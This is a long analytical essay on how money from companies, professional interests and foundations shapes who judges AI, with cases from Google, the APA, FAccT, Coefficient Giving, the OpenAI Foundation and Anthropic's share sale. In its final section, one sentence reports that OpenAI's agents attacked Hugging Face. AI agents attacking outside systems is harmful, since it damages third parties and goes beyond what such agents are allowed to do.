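In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to find out how much of that money comes from technology companies. They selected the 267 research professors with tenure (a permanent post), or on track for it, from the computer science staff lists of four leading universities: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' CVs and personal websites for any grant or award from 14 large companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei.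 They classed professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Could not be assessed | Funded, as a share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

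Critics of the industry often cite the finding that 58% of professors who wrote about AI ethics had taken company money. That figure covers only 33 of the 49 professors, because the other 16 had published too little about their funding. If none of those 16 had taken company money, the figure would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. The professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general. The industry seems to have funded AI research as a whole, and the ethics papers came from the same departments.

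When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company-funded doctorates and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had some tie. That number is less alarming than it looks, because a summer at Google ten years earlier counts as much as a large current grant. The study also didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. It covered computer scientists, many of whom work on mathematical definitions of fairness, and has no figure for the philosophers and lawyers who staff many ethics centres.

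The title of Abdalla and Abdalla's "The Grey Hoodie Project" refers to Project Whitecoat, in which tobacco companies secretly recruited scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of second-hand smoke. In 1954 the companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those responsible for protecting public health, and they set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council said it had spent more than $130m on independent research, but most of that research was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that Imperial Tobacco openly retaliated against Toronto's law faculty by ending its funding for the faculty's annual conference after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

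Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to their comparison between technology and tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have done more good than harm, and a death from lung cancer is easier to identify than damage to a democracy. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that proved their intentions, but no court has forced a similar release on AI ethics, so the study does not allege a deliberate plan. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. That is a fair way to get attention, but it is not evidence that the two industries behave alike. They have better evidence of a double standard at Google, which funded academics but dismissed a critical report on that funding because its rival Oracle had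 paid the group behind the report.

Later counts have used better records than CVs, and a study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues of social media research found that most ties went undisclosed. Abdalla and Abdalla propose that every researcher should post a complete funding history online, which would help with this. They supplied their own, which includes an internship at Google and support from the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got a third of its money from industry.

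### Munich and MIT

In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5m over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Critics said the company was buying respectability after a year of scandals over its users' data. The university and the institute's director, the philosopher Christoph Lütge, replied that the gift came without conditions and that Facebook would have no say in the research. Later that year the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported that Facebook would pay in yearly instalments and had not committed to paying all of them. Both accounts can be true, but if so, the institute depended on one large funder that could stop paying.

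In The Intercept in December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in the AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab, made the broader accusation that Silicon Valley had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws with penalties, and that universities had helped. Ochigame cited the advice Eric Schmidt took on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, and the conduct of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaigners. In November 2018 its staff asked academics to contribute to a joint statement on a Californian bill that would abolish cash bail and make more use of algorithms to decide whom to hold before trial. *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (Hassanpour, Nguyen et al., 2021) describes the episode as an attempt to influence legislation. Some participants from outside the companies concluded that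 neither MIT nor any other non-profit had real power in the partnership, and that their presence mainly made it look legitimate.

The partnership's eventual report, in April 2019, was harsher than that account suggests. It described serious shortcomings in the algorithms, and most of the experts it consulted thought them unfit for helping to detain anyone without an individual hearing. The Media Lab also produced some of the most damaging research on the industry. Joy Buolamwini's 2018 study there, written with Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial face analysis from IBM and Microsoft made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti answered criticism like Ochigame's in a paper on "ethics bashing". She argued that companies do misuse ethics, but that people who dismiss it for that reason give up the kind of reasoning they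 need to condemn the companies. Ochigame has good evidence of what companies hoped to gain from academic ethics, but weaker evidence that most academics gave it to them.

AI companies have continued to fund universities. TechCrunch reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was funding work at Duke University on predicting people's moral judgements, as part of a three-year, $1m grant, and that the lead researcher would not discuss the work. In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, which offered 15 institutions, including MIT, Harvard and Oxford, $50m in grants, computing and access to its models.

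### What tenure and peer review protect

A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious reasons, which do not include displeasing a donor. In 2020, Google wanted Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or publish it without its employees' names. They disagreed, and she lost her job that December in what Google called a resignation. Her co-author Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, kept her job after publishing the paper.

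Most people at an ethics centre are not in Bender's position. Postdoctoral researchers and programme managers work on contracts that end when a grant does, so they can lose their jobs when a donor leaves, even if the director does not. The director also has reasons to be careful. Hassanpour and colleagues cite *AI Index* figures showing that 65% of new AI PhD graduates in North America were going into industry by the time of its 2021 edition. A professor known for attacking the main employers may worry about her students' prospects, and a student may choose a supervisor with better connections.

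Peer review, in which other scholars check a paper before a journal accepts it, catches bad arguments and false claims, but it can't make up for research that nobody did because the grant was for something else. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that medicine had peer review throughout the years when tobacco companies funded research, and that medical researchers never regarded it as a sufficient defence against industry influence.

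Scholars who need a lot of computing power are much more exposed to company influence than those who don't. A team that wants to retrain a large model to see how it learns to flatter users may need a company's machines, which programmes like NextGenAI offer on the company's terms. A philosopher who argues from public facts that no algorithm should decide who waits for trial in jail needs a library and a salary. She is among the people best placed to make this argument if she has tenure and her centre has published something its largest donor disliked.

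## Professional bodies

A professional body speaks for thousands of practitioners, whereas a tenured professor who condemns a product speaks only for herself. The strongest bodies can also bar people from practising. But members usually fund the body and elect its leaders, and its verdicts affect their careers, so its judgement may not be independent of them.

### Where a profession's authority comes from

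A profession bases its claim to judge conduct on a written code, a duty to put the public before the employer, and the power to punish members who break the rules. Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* explains that associations historically adopted codes to establish their status as a profession and to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves, so the codes partly served the associations' own interests from the start.

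The power to punish also protects the individual practitioner. If a hospital manager tells a doctor to falsify a consent form, the doctor can reply that she would lose her licence. Hiring another doctor wouldn't help the manager, because the same rule binds every replacement.

The association that promotes a profession is often separate from the body that regulates it. The American Medical Association can expel a doctor, but only a state board can take away a licence. In Britain, the General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield in 2010 for dishonesty in research suggesting a link between a vaccine and autism. Lawyers have similar arrangements. A reader relying on a judgement from "the medical profession" should check which kind of body made it.

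Computing has no such licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society, can expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but the member can still write software. Many members also work for the companies that the society would have to judge. Aitken and colleagues found at least one industry author on 44 of the 100 language-processing papers they sampled. Meta, Apple, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu are among the 2026 sponsors of that field's main conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs it, says the event "could not take place without" its sponsors.

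### Psychologists and interrogation

The best-documented capture of a professional body is that of the American Psychological Association (APA). After the attacks of September 2001, military psychologists advised interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison camp. In November 2004 *The New York Times* reported on a leaked Red Cross document that described the coercion of prisoners there, in which psychologists were involved, as "tantamount to torture". The APA set up a task force, which met for three days in June 2005 and wrote twelve guidelines under which psychologists could support interrogations. The APA's board adopted them as an emergency measure less than a week later.

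Critics accused the American Psychological Association (APA) of collusion for years, and in 2014 its board hired a law firm to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) drew on interviews with 148 people and full access to the association's files. It concluded that key APA officials had colluded with the Department of Defense to issue loose guidelines that constrained the department no more than its own rules did.

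The choice of members did much to determine the outcome. Staff first proposed a fairly balanced list of ten. Then Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, wrote to the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, the day before the selection committee met. The committee chose six military or defence psychologists, five of whom she had named, although about 70% of the 111 nominees came from outside the military and government. Only three other members had a vote. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the APA's most influential department. He attended as an observer and spoke in support of the military members, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. Behnke also wrote emails that the non-voting chair sent to the group, as both later admitted.

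An early draft would have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist on the task force, wrote replacement wording without this ban. The final text did prohibit torture, but APA officials knew that the Bush administration defined torture very narrowly. This case fits the warning in the preamble to ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* that, without details, aspirations can become "high sounding but empty".

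According to Hoffman and colleagues, the officials mainly wanted to please the Department of Defense, though they also wanted good publicity and a growing profession. The department employed many psychologists, funded millions of dollars of their research and had run a project that trained some of them to prescribe drugs. In 2005 it was also deciding how far psychologists and psychiatrists could take part in interrogations, and the American Psychological Association did not want psychologists to lose the lead role. Truthdig's *Torture, Impunity and the American Psychological Association* reports that in 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association both barred their members from taking part in military interrogations. When a profession gives an unusually permissive verdict, neighbouring professions' decisions are a useful check.

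The APA's disciplinary system had also weakened. The APA had hired Behnke to run a more "educative" ethics programme, and disciplinary rulings fell sharply under him. The investigators found that officials mishandled complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them.

A government department was able to capture the American Psychological Association (APA) because APA officials believed that pleasing it would bring psychologists jobs and status. But in a 2008 ballot of members, about 59% of those voting wanted psychologists out of detention sites that broke international law, unless they were working for the detainees or for human rights groups.

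#### Objections and reforms

The investigators' conclusions were narrower than some headlines suggested. They found no evidence that APA officials knew of the "enhanced" interrogation programme, though the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. They also found that a much-criticised change to the ethics code, allowing psychologists to follow a law or order that conflicted with it, took shape before September 2001.

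Military psychologists reject the Hoffman Report's central finding. The Society for Military Psychology, a division of the APA, set up its own task force to respond, according to its *Hoffman Report* page. Three retired military psychologists sued for defamation, according to *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Much of the dispute concerns army guidance from March 2005. The plaintiffs argue that the military had already forbidden abuse by then. If so, APA guidelines that matched the military's rules did not permit abuse.

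In May 2026 an appeals court reversed the dismissal of the lawsuit and sent it back for the parties to gather evidence. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants' request for a rehearing, argues that the documents were ambiguous and that an honest misreading is not enough for defamation. A jury could decide that the investigators misread the army's rules, but that would not explain away how officials picked the task force or the undisclosed conflict of interest.

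Four top officials were fired, resigned or retired early after the investigation, according to OUPblog. In August 2015 the APA's governing council voted 156 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, and called for a panel to review the association's ethics processes (APA Division 28's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015)). The council kept the ban in 2018, when it blocked a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees. The British Psychological Society welcomed that decision (BPS 2018).

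The APA judged against its own interest when it paid for an investigation that ended the careers of some of its leaders. But it did so nine years after the task force met, and only because outside critics and a journalist had kept collecting evidence.

### A code without a licence

The ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The code puts the public good first, and the ACM intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it affects developers' decisions.

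The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version and had a link to the full text. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

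One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the cheating software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics, and 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have written it, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing about an actual scandal may influence developers more than reading principles, but the students who remembered the case may already have cared more about ethics.

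The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the comparison group had also read about ethical standards. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. The experiment also did not test a code backed by punishment. A developer who could lose a licence might have chosen differently, and would have had a better reason to refuse a manager who insisted.

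### The conference that studies AI's harms

The ACM also sponsors the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where researchers publish much of their work on the harms of AI. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics.

Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. A university team audited the software against an American hiring rule under which an employer that selects 50 of every 100 men should select at least 40 of every 100 women. The software passed. Pymetrics had funded the audit and limited its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The lead author sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.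 Reviewers did not see the authors' names, so they probably missed most of these ties. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

The paper disclosed the arrangement, and the auditors could not have examined the code without the company's consent. Young and colleagues do not show that any result was wrong. Their stronger objection is that the company chose the question the audit would answer. The software scored applicants by how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff, and passing the hiring rule does not settle whether employers should choose people that way.

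In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, two months after Timnit Gebru lost her job there. About a week later, the FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said that keeping the sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community", according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. He called the decision a "pause" in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, remained a sponsor.

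FAccT acted against its own financial interest when it turned down a sponsor's money, but Gebru had co-founded the conference and both women helped to run it. The suspension is therefore good evidence that FAccT will defend its own colleagues, and weaker evidence that it would give up money over harm to strangers, such as job applicants.

In 2022 the steering committee of the FAccT conference voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors, but accepted $75,000 each from DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reported that companies supplied 71% of that year's sponsorship, enough to cover about a third of the conference's costs. Registration fees alone would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of covering essential costs. Of the 72 steering committee members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with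 ties to Microsoft. Barocas himself worked at Microsoft, a conflict the review declared.

Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that nobody vote on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now pools all contributions, gives sponsors no say over the programme and states that accepting money implies no endorsement, but its voting procedure does not mention their recommendation. Steering committee members now publish statements about their funding, which the conference did not require in 2023. FAccT also published the paper accusing it of capture, which counts in its favour.

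### Protecting the public or protecting the work

Most professional bodies depend more on their members than on any company. AI may take over some of those members' work, which gives them a new interest to defend. A body's warning about AI can protect the public, its members' income, or both. Readers can ask who would lose money if everyone followed the warning, and what evidence would lead the body to withdraw it.

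In November 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) warned people not to use chatbots as a substitute for a qualified mental health professional. The advice protects vulnerable users, but it also directs them to the APA's members. However, the APA objected that the products lacked scientific evidence and adequate regulation, and a company could fix both. If the APA had raised an objection that no evidence could ever answer, it would look more like it was protecting its members' trade.

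The American Medical Association voted in June 2025 that clinical AI tools should give explanations that doctors can understand and act on, and that an independent third party should decide whether they do. Patients would benefit, and doctors would lose little. The association also wants to limit doctors' legal liability when they use AI. That may be fair to a doctor who cannot inspect the tool, but it could make it harder for an injured patient to win compensation, and the association has an obvious interest in protecting doctors.

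Lawyers provide better evidence that professional bodies can make judgements against their profession's interests. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, even when AI has cut a day's work to an hour. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a low-cost competitor to solicitors that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. The authority is separate from the Law Society, which represents solicitors. Solicitors' fees help to fund the authority, but it does not have to please them to keep its members.

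Engineers' interests are more mixed. The American National Society of Professional Engineers has long argued that licensed engineers should help decide whether self-driving cars are safe. An independent check would protect passengers, and reserving it for licence holders would also create work for the society's members.

In computing, FAccT's executive committee has published statements on AI warfare and on human rights, both linked from the conference's *Sponsors and Supporters* page. Committee members with ties to companies that sell to armed forces had a reason to prefer that the committee say nothing about AI warfare.

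Members' interests can affect their answers to some questions more than others, as a survey of AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 shows. Of the 475 respondents, 82% thought that AI as capable as people should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, but 70% opposed halting research on such AI until people know how to control it fully. Those who opposed a halt may be right, and they understand the subject better than most people, but a halt would have stopped some of their own work.

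## Philanthropic foundations

A foundation gives away money that usually came from one person or family. It has no members, customers or voters to please, so its trustees can publish judgements that would lose a professional association its subscriptions or a minister an election. A foundation can judge AI in its own name or pay other people to do so.

### Judging and paying others to judge

In April 1914 National Guard troops and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, 11 of them children. The Rockefeller family controlled the mining company. That autumn the Rockefeller Foundation, which the family had endowed a year earlier, hired Mackenzie King, a future prime minister of Canada, to study relations between employers and workers. A federal commission on labour disputes was already at work, and its chairman attacked the foundation's study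 as a way of protecting the family's business. Afterwards the foundation mostly paid outside institutes to study such questions.

Paying others removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the foundation still decided which institutes could afford to exist. Foundations usually work this way in AI, making many grants but publishing few moral judgements of their own. A grant is itself a kind of moral judgement. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, picks causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little money they already attract, and how much more money could achieve. Counting individuals requires a view on who counts, and the organisation includes farm animals. But foundations seldom publish their reasons for rejecting applicants, so a refusal can shape a debate without anyone having to defend it.

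Readers of a foundation's report should therefore ask who had the power to make its trustees change it. If the foundation paid an outside author, readers should also ask how long that author could manage without the grant.

### What an endowment protects

Coefficient Giving argues that companies neglect people who can't pay and governments neglect people who can't vote. AI safety is neglected too, because a company that advances the technology collects the rewards while others bear much of the risk. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy should back causes with "a strong ethical argument" that might never win a majority.

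This freedom also lets foundations persist in their mistakes. Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has poor feedback. Unlike a company that misjudges its customers, a foundation that misjudges a moral question can carry on for a century without running out of money.

A foundation can still be controlled through its founder, its trustees or its investments. The Ford Foundation shows how all three forms of control can weaken. It sold its last shares in the Ford Motor Company in 1974. Two years later Henry Ford's grandson resigned as a trustee, complaining that the foundation's work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it, but he could not withdraw the money.

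Founders who are still alive and hand over money year by year keep much more control. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has mostly directed the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures held $7.94 billion in 2024 and spent $377m, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. That year it withdrew from several causes that Open Philanthropy's staff had been supporting, reportedly including research on whether digital minds could have interests. The grants could end even if the staff still supported them. Coefficient Giving has since looked for other donors, who supplied more than $200m in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

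### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30m over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

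Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, OpenAI was mainly gaining a respected funder's endorsement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about advanced AI for years before OpenAI existed, got an eighth as much that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017).

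The case for the grant was that a director who cared about safety could argue for it from inside. Outsiders can't tell how well this worked, because boards meet in private. The grant does not seem to have created lasting loyalty to the management. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left, and later voted to dismiss Sam Altman. But while Karnofsky held the seat, the field's largest funder shared responsibility for a company that the funder's grantees might need to criticise.

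The later ties were to Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with five others in 2021. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, joined its staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board. According to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit.

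Giving up a stake worth billions removes the couple's personal interest, but the unnamed non-profit still has one because its future grants depend on Anthropic's value. If the non-profit funds groups that judge AI companies, a reader checking those groups needs to know. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personally at stake than the companies do. Naming the non-profit would make his claims easier to believe.

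### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit that once employed OpenAI's researchers is now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to a tax filing reported by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By that estimate, it is the largest American charity by assets. Its shares amounted to about 26% of the company.

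The OpenAI Foundation's giving has been small compared with its assets. It awarded about $41m in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets, though it had started the year with only $14m on hand and the restructuring came in October. It then pledged $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026).

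The OpenAI Foundation can restrain OpenAI but grows poorer if it does. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics called Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". According to the same article, OpenAI has sent subpoenas to non-profits that criticised it, as part of litigation over the restructuring. This gives an ethics centre that wants a grant from the foundation reason to be cautious about criticising OpenAI.

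The OpenAI Foundation's choice of work also matters. Its website describes the resilience programme as supporting "practical technical solutions" that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The grants may do a lot of good, but the programme, like OpenAI's expert council, is more about how to build AI than whether to build it.

### Giving that rises and falls with one share price

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where the resulting charitable money may come from.

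| Source | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each | Anthropic has put in the shares but set no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion at $95 each | Many employees cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | About $53 billion at $95 each | Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged |
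| The seven co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at $83 each | Pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can revoke them |

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so anyone who takes the fund's money has Anthropic as a funder. Money from Anthropic's employees is more independent of management, since thousands of people will choose the recipients, but they all own Anthropic shares.

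Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million shares. If one of them put 80% of those, 192 million shares, into a foundation, it would have $15.9 billion at $83 a share. It would give away about $800m a year if it gave 5% of its assets, roughly the legal minimum for private foundations in the United States. Suppose an institute it funds then concluded that Anthropic ought to stop selling its most capable models, and the share price fell by 10% as governments started to agree. The foundation would lose about $1.6 billion, and its annual giving would fall by about $80m. A foundation of the same size with only 2% of its money in Anthropic would lose about $32m.

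| | All in Anthropic shares | 2% in Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the verdict | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Loss when the price falls by 10% | $1.6 billion | $32m |
| Giving lost each year | $80m | $1.6m |

The $80m would pay for more than fifty institutes on the budget that Facebook announced for the one in Munich. A founder who sincerely wants to cure malaria could correctly believe that people had died because of the institute's report. That would give him an unselfish reason to regret the verdict, and he might act on that reason more readily than on a selfish one.

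Most moral verdicts won't affect a share price, though. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading, and the first foundation would have lost just as much whether or not an institute existed. The incentive is negligible for an essay about chatbots' manners but serious for a call to halt training or pass a strict law. It can also favour harsh verdicts, since one on OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic.

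The foundation could remove most of the problem by selling its shares and buying a broad mix of investments. Anthropic's founders cannot do so yet, because the terms of the share sale restrict them for up to a year. The Public Benefit Fund depends even more on the share price. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the price above a baseline, reportedly $83. The fund's shares are worth $70 billion at $83 and would be worth $105 billion at $124.50. The extra 2% would add about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the price could more than double the fund's value.

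The figures change quickly. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. Less than a month later, the public share price raised that value to $112 billion. Canelakes put the total from the other three sources at $144 billion on 23 November. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which by the same calculation would add more than $50 billion.

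Charities are already preparing for this money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is building up a supply of mobile phones for future recipients. This is sensible planning, and GiveDirectly doesn't judge AI companies. But an ethics institute that hired staff in the expectation of gifts from Anthropic's employees would depend on those gifts before receiving any.

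### Older money, and whether it is clean

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500m over five years so that people, and not only technology companies, shape how AI develops. The partners include Ford, MacArthur, whose money came from insurance and property, and Mellon, whose money came from banking. A one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of its promised charity by more than three times the plan's total budget. Still, $100m a year could support many critics, and none of the ten foundations got its endowment from an AI lab.

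Half of them do have roots in computing:

- The Packard Foundation grew from Hewlett-Packard shares.
- Omidyar Network comes from the founder of eBay.
- The Kapor Foundation comes from the founder of Lotus, an early software company.
- The Siegel Family Endowment comes from a co-founder of Two Sigma, an investment firm that relies heavily on machine learning.
- The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, which has long earned most of its income from Google for making Google its default search engine.

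The Packard Foundation's endowment was concentrated in technology shares and lost more than half its value when they crashed between 2000 and 2002. The foundation had to cut staff and grants.

The partners with no technology founder also have some financial exposure to the industry. When they launched Humanity AI, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. A foundation with 40% of its money in a fund that tracks the index would have had about 13% in those companies. If all seven had fallen by 10%, it would have lost about 1.3% of its assets, compared with 10% for the founder's foundation in the example above. Some holdings are more direct. The Ford Foundation, for example, reportedly bought Anthropic shares when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in 2024.

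Readers can check the investments of American private foundations, which must list them in their public annual tax returns. Owning an index fund is a weak reason to doubt a foundation's verdict on one lab, and a somewhat better reason to ask whether it would be reluctant to reach a verdict that hurt the whole industry. Older endowments still have a clear advantage, because their trustees can sell their shares in any company they want to judge.

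### When the only donor fails

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Much of this was for reducing risks from AI and pandemics. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, and his colleagues. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably not honour many of its promised grants. Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years for fraud.

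The grantees lost their funding because FTX went bankrupt, which had nothing to do with their work or the donor's opinion of them. A check on his motives would not have caught that risk. Some also lost money they had already received, because the company's administrators demanded it back. The Alignment Research Center, from which the evaluator METR later grew, announced that it would return its $1.25m because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Reserves from a single donor may therefore offer less protection than they appear to.

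Open Philanthropy invited the Future Fund's stranded grantees to apply to it. This helped them but made the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. The two funders had never been fully separate in staff or fortunes. Nick Beckstead investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI and later ran the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy was already scaling back some plans in 2022 because the technology shares behind its budget had fallen.

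Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that people in effective altruism have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. A body that judges AI and is funded by five hundred Anthropic employees would seem to have broad support, but whenever Anthropic's shares fell, those employees would in effect be one donor. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, charity director Jeff Kaufman makes the fair point that even if AI shares crashed, nobody would demand the return of gifts that staff had made from honestly earned shares. The recipients' funding would still end suddenly.

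### Whether the money taints the field

Many researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI are paid, directly or indirectly, with Moskovitz's money, and many may soon be paid with money from Anthropic's staff. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer also quotes a warning that critics could portray groups that take this money as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders.

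Karnofsky's position shows how hard capture is to avoid. He led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has also pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do these reviews.

But philanthropic money also pays for people who scrutinise the labs. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36m in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, accepts that the grant was worthwhile but worries about future grants, because independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on how investors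 value them.

Redwood is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI invited it and a finding that embarrassed OpenAI would not have cost Anthropic's shareholders anything. Criticism of Anthropic is a better test. Moskovitz passed it on the day of the share sale, when he told The New York Times that Anthropic and every other leading lab "should slow down and stop racing". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, did something similar when it published Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the article. Neither case shows how Coefficient Giving would treat a grantee that campaigned against Anthropic for years.

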